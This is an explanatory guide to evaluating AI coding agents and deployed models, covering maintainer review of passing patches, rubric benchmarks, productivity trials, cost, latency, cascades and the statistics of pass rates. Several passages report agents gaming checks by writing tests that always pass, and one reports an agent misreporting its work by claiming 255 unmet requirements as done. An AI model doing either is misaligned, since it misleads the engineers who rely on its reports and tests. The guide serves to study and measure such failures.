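The gap between the test score and the acceptance rate then falls from 36 points to 25. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the actual average gap from 35 points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

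The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. With that range, the adjusted rate in the example would be between 30% and 44%, which is still far below 60%.

Maintainers rejected passing patches because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code or were badly written. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Maintainers therefore reject some passing patches because the tests miss bugs, and others because of qualities that ordinary tests don't measure.

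The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. If the retailer's engineer wrote "please call the existing price function", the agent could probably fix the patch in a minute. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also worked without the project's automated checks. METR favoured the agents in other ways, by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling reviewers to ignore missing tests.

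The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would suggest the gap was growing. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, so the study is weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

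### Building a maintainer's standards into the score

METR's method requires new reviews for every new model. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers instead write down their standards once, so that software and LLM judges can apply them to any patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

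Every task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some are **blockers**, meaning faults that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets. A rubric for the discount bug might look like this:

| Criterion | How the grader checks it | Blocker? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle still costs $36 after the address changes | Hidden test | Yes | 40% |
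| The agent's own test detects the bug | Runs that test on the old code | Yes | 20% |
| The patch changes only the basket code | Script lists the changed files | Yes | 10% |
| The patch uses the existing price function | LLM judge | No | 20% |
| Names follow the project's conventions | LLM judge | No | 10% |

The patch with the copied calculation would score 80%. A patch that fixed the bug but also redesigned the address page would score zero, even if it passed every test.

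Agents sometimes write tests that pass no matter what the code does, so the tests wouldn't catch the bug if it came back. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the original code and requires them to fail. A test that always fails would also satisfy this check, so a team that copies the idea should run the test on the fixed code too. The scope check can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds, or use an LLM to confirm that the changes stay inside one function.

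For tasks with many valid solutions, an LLM adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This would have prevented the pylint fault, where the tests required a function name that the issue didn't mention. But an LLM that changes a test too freely could let a wrong patch pass.

The blockers can be demanding. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. This counts as a blocker under the rubric, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and left a comment. METR's reviewers similarly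 disagreed with earlier decisions to merge human patches.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. The best models' scores fell, and the differences between models grew:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Drop from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
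| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker, because no patch can score more than 100%. The share is higher if some of those patches lost points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

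Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. If the discount also disappeared when a customer changed the delivery date, a thorough agent would find and fix both faults, even though the issue mentions only the address. Grading agents on the second fix comes close to a flaw that OpenAI found in older benchmarks, whose tests checked for behaviour the issue didn't request. Cognition justifies this by saying that its criteria cover only what an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. It is reasonable to hold an engineer to the same standard, but someone has to decide what can be inferred.

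Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. It also keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the rubrics. The announcement of the first version says that FrontierCode's "false positive rate" is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but it elsewhere applies the same figure to all grading errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists scores from Cognition's own data, so it isn't an independent check.

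Cognition does put a lot of work into testing its rubrics. Each task's author tries lazy, incorrect and alternative patches, much as ExpertCrowd-SWE does. The author also has to write four solutions of different quality, and their rubric scores should be spread out between 0 and 100%.

### Assignments with missing information

FrontierCode's prompts are short, but each contains the request. At work, an engineer often has to ask colleagues what they want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. At the retailer, the legal department might know which discounts can't apply to gift cards, while the accounts department knows how to record them.

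Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and some records contradict each other. The work is far larger than a typical SWE-bench task, since the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

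| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two columns are compatible because an agent can meet most requirements and still complete few assignments. If an assignment had ten independent requirements and an agent met each one 79% of the time, it would complete fewer than one assignment in ten. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap on Stripe Evals, which tests how well agents connect software to the payment company Stripe. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

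Missing information explains only part of the failures on SWE-CoWork. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the new tests but completed no more assignments than before. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but when a colleague asked it to wait, it did not follow up in 153 of 450 cases. It also failed to implement many of the requirements it had collected.

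A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the colleagues, and nobody has tested whether real colleagues would answer the same way. They may not, since the support assistant's simulated customers were more forthcoming than real people.

An all-or-nothing score can also make an agent look less useful than it is. If an agent writes 3,000 lines and one test fails, an engineer may finish the job in an hour if they know what is missing. Opus 5.5's reports were a poor guide to what was missing, since 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as done failed their tests. For the retailer, an agent that stops halfway and lists the remaining work is easier to use than one that wrongly reports success.

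### Private company code

Open-source projects may not resemble the retailer's repository, with its tax rules, old payment systems and unwritten conventions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code that the company licensed from businesses. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and some customers are exempt. The agent must work out how to handle each case from the code and connected services.

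Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI with 31.2%. However, Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so a single task that happens to suit one agent can raise its score by up to ten points. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs, compared with 27 for GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the tasks helps measure how consistently an agent handles them, but it doesn't make them more representative of other companies' work.

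The low scores are still a useful warning to a company that expects agents to score 80% or more, as they do on older public benchmarks. But the scores don't measure how well the code was written, because a run counts as resolved when it meets the verifier's requirements, even if the company's engineers wouldn't have merged the code.

### Do agents save engineers time?

Acceptance doesn't reliably show whether a patch was useful, because a rejected patch can give an engineer a good start and an accepted one can take all afternoon to review. Comparing how long engineers take with and without AI is a more direct test.

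METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was speeding them up, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026). The retailer therefore can't rely on asking its engineers whether the coding agent saves time.

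The slowdown was surprising because the best models of early 2025 could already resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers it slightly less surprising now that maintainers have rejected so many patches that passed the tests, because developers would have had to fix or discard similar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

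By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put off some developers. Time spent on a task was also hard to record when developers did something else while an agent worked.

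A later analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated how much these missing cases could matter. Its estimate was a 20% speedup under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, so this is closer to a test of what is possible than a best estimate.

Another way to avoid this problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI or choose their own tasks, which removes the main flaw of the second trial. But the pilot compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and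 it covers one task whose result is easy to measure in seconds. It provides little evidence about work where a reviewer has to approve the design.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers that later stage, using company records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare those that had adopted them with those that had not yet done so. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced.

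Code review was the main obstacle with agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that many passing patches aren't ready to merge. The retailer could therefore misjudge its agent by counting only the patches it writes. If the agent saves one engineer three hours of coding but adds an hour of review for each of two reviewers, the company saves one hour.

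### Who decides whether code is good?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can also replace human reviewers. Its most direct evidence of their ability is the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. This is weak evidence that agents can review code, because the scores measure whether patches pass tests, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed. An agent can also be good at writing patches without being good at spotting another agent's mistakes, so a company should test the two abilities separately.

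Tests are the easiest way to check whether the discount code works. But to find out whether the patch is easy to maintain, the retailer needs a person or an LLM judge, just as it does for the support assistant's replies. FrontierCode uses both, with maintainers choosing the blockers and LLMs grading the code's style.

The retailer could build a review judge from its past pull requests and check it against the reviewers' decisions, as it checks the support assistant's judge against an expert. However, past decisions are not always right. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had merged, so when the judge disagrees with an old decision, another engineer may agree with the judge. Before tuning the judge, the team should have two engineers independently review some of the same patches. If one would block a patch for copying the price calculation and the other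 would accept it, they have to agree on a rule before they can test whether the judge follows it.

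## How do cost and response time enter the evaluation?

A support assistant that takes a minute to answer will lose customers even if every answer is right, and a model that labels a million messages a day can cost thousands of dollars. Teams therefore measure cost and response time in the same trials as quality.

### What one result costs

Suppose the retailer also uses a model to send each of its million daily messages to one of ten departments, such as repairs or deliveries. Model providers charge by the token, and output usually costs several times as much as input. They charge much less for cached input, which is text at the start of a prompt that they have already processed in an earlier call. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a call as:

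cost = new input × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price

A cache write stores text for later calls. The retailer writes its instructions to the cache once and reads them thousands of times, so the cost of writing hardly matters here. With imaginary prices, one label from a large model might cost:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
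|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, read from the cache | 3,000 | $0.50 | $0.0015 |
| The customer's message | 200 | $5 | $0.0010 |
| Output | 60 | $25 | $0.0015 |
| Total | | | $0.0040 |

Without caching, the same label would cost $0.0175. Caching generally works only when prompts begin with identical text, so a team that puts the customer's message before the instructions loses the discount. Adding 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer would cost nearly as much, raising the total to $0.0165.

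Token prices alone are a poor guide to cost. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on tasks such as classification and extraction. It includes two small models, GLiDE v1.2 and Drex Max v1.1, whose token prices differ by only 33%. GLiDE costs nearly eight times as much per task as Drex Max, mainly because its provider charges for the whole document again with every question.

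When a system often fails, **cost per successful result** is more informative than cost per attempt:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

The cost of each fix from a coding agent includes the time engineers spend reviewing every patch, including the bad ones. If one agent costs $4 per issue and fixes half of them, and another costs $12 and fixes 60%, each fix costs $8 with the first and $20 with the second before review. If each review costs $60, those figures rise to $128 and $120. The second agent is cheaper per fix when a review costs more than $36.

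### Measuring response time

**Latency** is the time between a request and its result. Suppose one version of the support assistant answers 90 of 100 requests in two seconds and the other ten in 30 seconds, while a second version answers every request in five seconds. Their average latencies are similar, at 4.8 and 5 seconds, but a customer who receives four replies from the first version has about a 34% chance of waiting 30 seconds at least once, if slow replies occur independently.

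Teams therefore report both the median, the time within which half the requests finish, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% finish. The uneven version has a median of two seconds and a 95th percentile of 30 seconds, while the steady version has five seconds for both. The 95th percentile takes more data to estimate than the median, because with 40 timed requests it depends on the slowest two or three.

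In a chat, the customer can start reading before the reply is complete, so the team also measures the **time to first token**. The rest of the wait depends on how fast the model writes:

total time = time to first token + output tokens / tokens per second

A 200-token reply takes 2.5 seconds if the first token arrives after half a second and the model writes 100 tokens per second. Latency and output speed both vary widely between models. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the shortest latency, at 0.35 seconds, and Mercury 2 had the fastest output, at 939 tokens per second. These figures describe single calls. When the assistant has to find an order and issue a refund before it writes anything, the customer waits for all those steps, so the team should measure response time from the moment the customer presses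 "send".

**Throughput** is the number of items a system finishes in a given time. A million messages a day averages about 12 a second. If each label takes two seconds, the retailer needs about 24 calls running at once, and more at busy times. A provider's limit on simultaneous calls can rule out a slow model even when the delay is acceptable.

Many providers offer a discount, typically around half, on **batch processing**, which returns results within a day or so instead of immediately. The retailer can use it to relabel last year's messages or run the classifier's test suite, but not to handle urgent messages, such as those about smoking dryers.

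### Choosing between quality and cost

A model is on the **quality-cost frontier** if no cheaper model does at least as well. (Researchers also call this the Pareto frontier.) The Decision Index shows what such a choice looks like for high-volume work. Three of the models on its frontier are:

| Model | Score out of 100 | Cost per million tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | 73 | $102 | 0.28 seconds |
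| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | 76 | $1,530 | 11.34 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | 77 | $6,240 | 32.65 seconds |

GLiDE is not on the frontier, because Drex Max does at least as well for $102 as GLiDE does for $780.

The frontier narrows the choice of models, but teams still have to decide whether a higher score is worth the price. Haiku scores four points higher than Drex Max on the index and costs 61 times as much. Part of the index involves reading a document and answering 15 questions about it. Haiku gets 99% of the individual answers right and Drex Max 97%, but Haiku gets all 15 right on 92% of the documents, compared with 63% for Drex Max. If one wrong field makes an invoice unusable, Haiku may be worth the higher price.

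A team can put a price on errors, as the urgency classifier's team did when it set a threshold, and pick the model with the lowest combined cost. When nobody can agree on that price, the team can set minimum requirements instead. It might require that at least 96% of messages reach the right department and that 95% of labels arrive within 15 seconds, then take the cheapest option that meets both.

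### A cascade of two models

The retailer can use more than one model. In a **cascade**, a small model handles every item first, and items with low-confidence answers go to a large model. A **router** instead chooses a model for each item before any model answers.

Suppose a small model costs $0.0002 per message and the large one $0.004, and the small model passes on 15% of the messages. The cost per item is:

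cost = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

For a million messages, that is $200 + $600 = $800, compared with $4,000 if the large model labels everything. If the small model is right on 97% of the messages it keeps and the large model on 95% of the rest, the overall accuracy is:

0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 95% = 96.7%

The team has to compare this with what each model would achieve alone. Suppose the small model would get only 70% of the passed-on messages right, and the large model would get 98% of the others right:

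| Method | Cost per million messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $200 | 93.0% |
| Random mix of the two | $800 | 93.7% |
| Cascade | $800 | 96.7% |
| Large model only | $4,000 | 97.6% |

The random mix sends about 16% of messages straight to the large model, regardless of their content. It is a useful baseline because, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out, anyone with two agents can reach every point on the line between them by choosing at random. A cascade is worth building only if its results lie clearly above that line.

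With a minimum of 96%, the cascade is the cheapest acceptable option, but including the cost of errors can change the choice. The cascade saves $3,200 a day but sends 8,500 more messages to the wrong department than the large model would. If each of those messages costs $0.50 in staff time, the extra errors cost $4,250 a day, which is more than the cascade saves, and the retailer should pay for the large model.

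A cascade suits the urgency classifier even less. If the small model classifies a message about a dryer that "smells a bit funny" as not urgent with high confidence, the message never reaches the large model. With 10,000 urgent messages a day and a cost of $100 per miss, 32 additional misses would cancel the $3,200 saving.

### Testing the rule that passes items on

A cascade depends on the small model having low confidence when it is wrong. To test this, the team labels a random sample of the messages the small model handled itself, since no other model checks those. It also tests the large model on the harder messages that the small model passed on. In the example, the large model is right 97.6% of the time overall but only 95% on those messages. If the team trained the small model to reproduce the large model's answers (distillation), the two may share mistakes. Their agreement is then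 weak evidence that an answer is correct, so people should provide the labels.

The Decision Index takes confidence into account. Artificial Analysis scores each answer as:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the model's confidence in its answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. A wrong answer at 60% confidence scores higher, at 32, because a cascade would be more likely to pass the question to the next model. The score is equivalent to averaging the results over every possible confidence cutoff.

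With this scoring, a less accurate model can be just as good a first stage. The small model Clef answered every question correctly on 36% of the documents with 15 questions, and Celeris-1.1 Decision did so on 24%, but their scores were equal because Celeris was better calibrated. Across the whole index, Clef costs $859 per million tasks and Celeris costs $14. However, a team that has already chosen a cutoff should compare models at that cutoff, because an average over all cutoffs includes many it would never use.

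After release, the team also has to monitor the share of messages the small model passes on. If the retailer starts selling electric bicycles and the small model has low confidence on messages that mention them, the share might rise from 15% to 30% and the daily cost from $800 to $1,400. A drop to 5% would cut the daily cost to $400, but it can be worse than a rise because an updated model may have become overconfident and started keeping messages it should pass on. The team should investigate a large change in either direction.

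A cascade also has uneven response times. With the times for Drex Max and GPT-6 Luna in the table above, 85% of messages would get a label in about 0.3 seconds and the rest in 11.6. The delay would show in the 95th percentile but not in the median.

### What a coding task costs

Coding agents cost far more per item. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026) that Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting averages $12.61 a task on Artificial Analysis' coding index. That would pay for 3,000 of the retailer's department labels. But the agent handles only 30 issues a day, so at that price it would cost about $380 a day, compared with $4,000 for labeling every message with the large model.

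The same report ranks GitHub's Copilot Fusion Max first on the index in December 2026 with 60 points, followed by Gemini 4 Neon in Google's Antigravity CLI with 59 and Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code with 58. Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* (2026) explains that Copilot Fusion draws on several models and can give a task to one of them, use a cascade, or have models critique the work. It averages $4.13 a task, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claims on that basis that it cuts costs by up to 67%. Many developers would probably save less, because the comparison is with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting and they would choose a cheaper one.

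An October test on an earlier version of the index gives more detail about where the savings came from. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) compares it with Claude Code and with Devin Fusion, which combines Opus 5.5 with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna:

| Agent | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | About 62 | $11.42 | About 14 million |
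| Devin Fusion | 62 | $8.00 | About 10 million |
| Copilot Fusion | About 60 | $5.59 | 7.2 million |

All three cost roughly 80 cents per million tokens on average. The combined systems therefore seem to have saved money mainly by using fewer tokens, although people usually recommend them because they send work to cheaper models.

The two-point gap in the total score also hides differences between kinds of work. Copilot Fusion scored 71 on Terminal-Bench, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, but trailed it 51 to 56 on FrontierCode. The retailer needs patches that its engineers will accept, so the FrontierCode gap is more relevant than the total. At October's prices, Copilot Fusion would save the retailer about $175 a day on 30 issues, but a few extra hours of reviewing and repairing patches would cancel out that saving.

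The index's costs are based on public token prices, including the discount for cached input. They leave out subscriptions, which many developers use, as well as infrastructure and the cost of supervising the agent. The index also reports the average time the agent ran per task, excluding the time needed to start its environment or grade its work. A developer would wait longer than that for a patch.

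### Does spending more raise the score?

A team can often raise a coding agent's score by paying for longer reasoning or more attempts. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of issues at $4 an attempt. If it gets a second attempt whenever the tests fail, and the attempts are independent, it fixes 84% at an average cost of $5.60 per issue. The average cost per fix is $6.67 with or without the second attempt.

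This works only if there is a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Tests can do that, imperfectly, for the discount bug, but no program can check which of two department labels is right. The attempts also aren't independent. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time, and a second attempt at tasks like those wastes money.

More reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. They compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and in 21 of them accuracy stayed the same or fell at the higher setting. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. Several benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so some of the drops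 may be due to chance.

Expensive models didn't reliably do better either. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. These models are old, so the rankings won't help the retailer much, but the results are a good reason to include a cheap model in every comparison.

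Kapoor and colleagues also compare two web-browsing agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points. One cost $171 and the other $1,577. They use this ninefold difference to show how much the harness matters, but the agents also ran different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness may explain only part of it.

Srinivasan and Menzies reanalyzed the leaderboard's public records a year later. On 48 software issues, the highest-scoring agent cost $170.78 in total, while another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. With so few tasks, even a gap that large could be due to chance. Across seven benchmarks, they compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one and found no statistically clear gain in accuracy in 27 of 35 comparisons. The cheaper agents may still be worse, but a buyer who pays five times as much because of such a ranking has little evidence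 of getting better accuracy.

The published costs also contained errors. The leaderboard listed one run at $489.29, but its token records implied $41.76, apparently because the software had counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 used prices from before a large price cut, so their listed costs were five times what they would be at the new rates. The median entry was correct, so a team can use such figures to make a shortlist, but it should recalculate an agent's cost before choosing it.

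### Which systems have to be fast?

Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents, not just coding agents, don't have to answer within seconds. Of the 53 survey respondents who answered the question, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. The agents did work such as preparing insurance approvals and helping engineers investigate faults. Even when they took several minutes, they were about ten times faster than a person.

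Only five of the 20 had to respond in real time. For the voice agents among them, latency was the main difficulty, because a caller notices even a pause of a few seconds. The survey covered agents, so it provides little evidence about single-call systems such as the urgency classifier.

The acceptable response time depends on whether somebody is waiting. The retailer's support assistant has to answer within seconds in a chat but could take ten minutes over an email. Coding tools vary too, since a developer expects a suggested line of code almost immediately but can leave an agent to work on an issue during lunch. The team should set a time limit for each use and test the system under those conditions. Kapoor and colleagues did not publish response times because they ran so many trials at once that providers' usage limits could have slowed some of them.

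Cost doesn't clearly separate the two kinds either. Most teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used the strongest models they could get, and teams described running costs as negligible next to the salaries of the doctors or engineers whose time the systems saved. Running costs mattered more at high volume, and one team had so many requests that it trained its own model and ran it on hardware the company already owned.

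### The cost of testing

Running the department classifier on 2,000 stored messages costs $8 with the large model. Labeling the messages costs far more, because it takes staff about 33 hours at a minute per message. For a coding agent, the runs are the expensive part. At the index's average, three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $3,800 with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and about $1,200 with Copilot Fusion.

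Comparing many agents is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, and still left the most expensive model out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected testing it to cost around $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which includes later additions to the leaderboard, puts the cost of 242 agents' runs on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $46,000, or $190 per agent.

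A team can save money by dropping weak candidates early. In **successive halving**, the team gives every agent the same small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and splits the next round's budget among the rest, repeating until one agent is left. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with past results from 34 runs on the 48 software issues. Testing everything cost $5,400. Successive halving needed $354 to reach an 80% success rate, where success meant picking an affordable agent with no detectable difference in results from the best affordable one. The simulation assumed that the team knew the cost of each trial in advance, which it normally wouldn't. Without that knowledge, the method had a smaller advantage.

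Another way to save money is to test only on tasks of medium difficulty, because tasks that every agent passes or fails don't help to rank the agents. But using only medium tasks underestimated the cost of the full set of 48 issues by about 20%. The hardest issues cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the medium ones, since agents spend longer on problems they eventually fail. A team that selects tasks this way should estimate costs from a separate random sample.

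### How falling prices date a decision

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a science exam cost 30 cents per question in January 2025, and within 18 months it cost $0.0004. Prices fall fastest for new abilities, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the retailer's costs may fall at a different rate.

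If prices did fall 13-fold, a year from now a model as good as today's large one could label all million messages for about $310 a day. That is less than the cascade costs now, and the retailer would maintain one model instead of two. A cascade that takes six months to build might never save enough to cover the cost of building it.

Other estimates of the price decline are much lower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found from more than 21,000 published prices that token prices for a given level of quality roughly halved each year. At that rate, the large model would still cost about $1,900 a day after a year, and the cascade would remain attractive. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu estimates prices across the whole market. The choice of benchmark also matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research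 in which the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, since last year's quality gets cheaper but a buyer who always moves to the newest model may pay as much as before. The retailer can benefit from falling prices on the department labels, where a fixed standard is good enough, but it may see no saving on the coding agent if it keeps upgrading to get more issues fixed.

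A team that stores the token counts, date and price list for each trial can update an old cost comparison in minutes when a provider changes its prices. A new model requires new trials because it may use three times as many tokens for the same patch.

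## How many cases and repeated runs does a comparison need?

The support assistant's team has rewritten the prompt. The old version passed 170 of the suite's 200 test cases and the new one passes 178, a rise from 85% to 89%. Before releasing the new prompt, the team wants to know whether it is better or whether the rise is due to chance.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

The 200 cases stand for all the conversations the assistant might have, and another 200 would have given a slightly different pass rate. The **standard error** measures the typical size of this difference. For a pass rate p on n independent cases, it is:

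standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 85% on 200 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

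The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the assistant passes all 20 of 20 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which is designed for such results, gives a range of 84% to 100%. The formula also doesn't account for grading errors, so a team that uses an LLM judge has to correct for those separately.

### Two versions on the same cases

Both prompts ran on the same 200 cases, so the team can make a **paired comparison**, which looks only at the cases where the results differ. If each prompt had run on a different set of 200 cases, the margin for the difference between them would be 6.6 points, and a gain of 4 points would be weak evidence that the new prompt is better. Suppose the results differ on 20 cases. The new prompt passes 14 that the old one failed, and fails 6 that the old one passed.

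If the prompts were equally good, each of these 20 cases would be like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time. This 12% is the p-value, and it is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain is not statistically significant. A 15 to 5 split would have been significant, with a p-value of 4%. The paired margin is 4.3 points, so the new prompt could plausibly be anywhere from slightly worse to 8 points better.

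If the two prompts cost the same, the new one is still the better bet. Before switching, the team should read the six cases that got worse, because one wrong refund may matter more than several clearer explanations.

Pairing helps because the same cases tend to be hard for both versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about as large as that of one model's score. The retailer's figures fit this, at 2.2 and 2.5 points. An exact comparison needs the result for every case, which many leaderboards don't publish.

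Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% level, with one trial per case, it comes to:

cases needed = 7.85 × (share of cases that differ − gain²) / gain²

If the versions differ on 10% of cases, the team needs about 480 cases to detect a gain of 4 percentage points and almost 2,000 to detect a gain of 2. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example where detecting a 3-point gain takes 969. The example understates how much pairing helps, and its own assumptions give about 730, but 1,000 is the right order of magnitude.

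Detecting a large improvement takes far fewer cases, which is why 20 to 50 can be enough early on. For example, if a new prompt raises passes from 12 to 21 out of 30, with ten cases getting better and one getting worse, the p-value is about 1%.

### More cases or more trials?

So far, each version has had one trial per case. A team can also run every case several times and average the results, which reduces one of two sources of error:

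variance = between-case variance / n + within-case variance / (n × K)

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of trials per case. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Between-case variance arises because some cases are harder than others, and within-case variance arises because the same system can pass a case once and fail it the next time. More trials per case reduce only the within-case part, while more cases reduce both parts.

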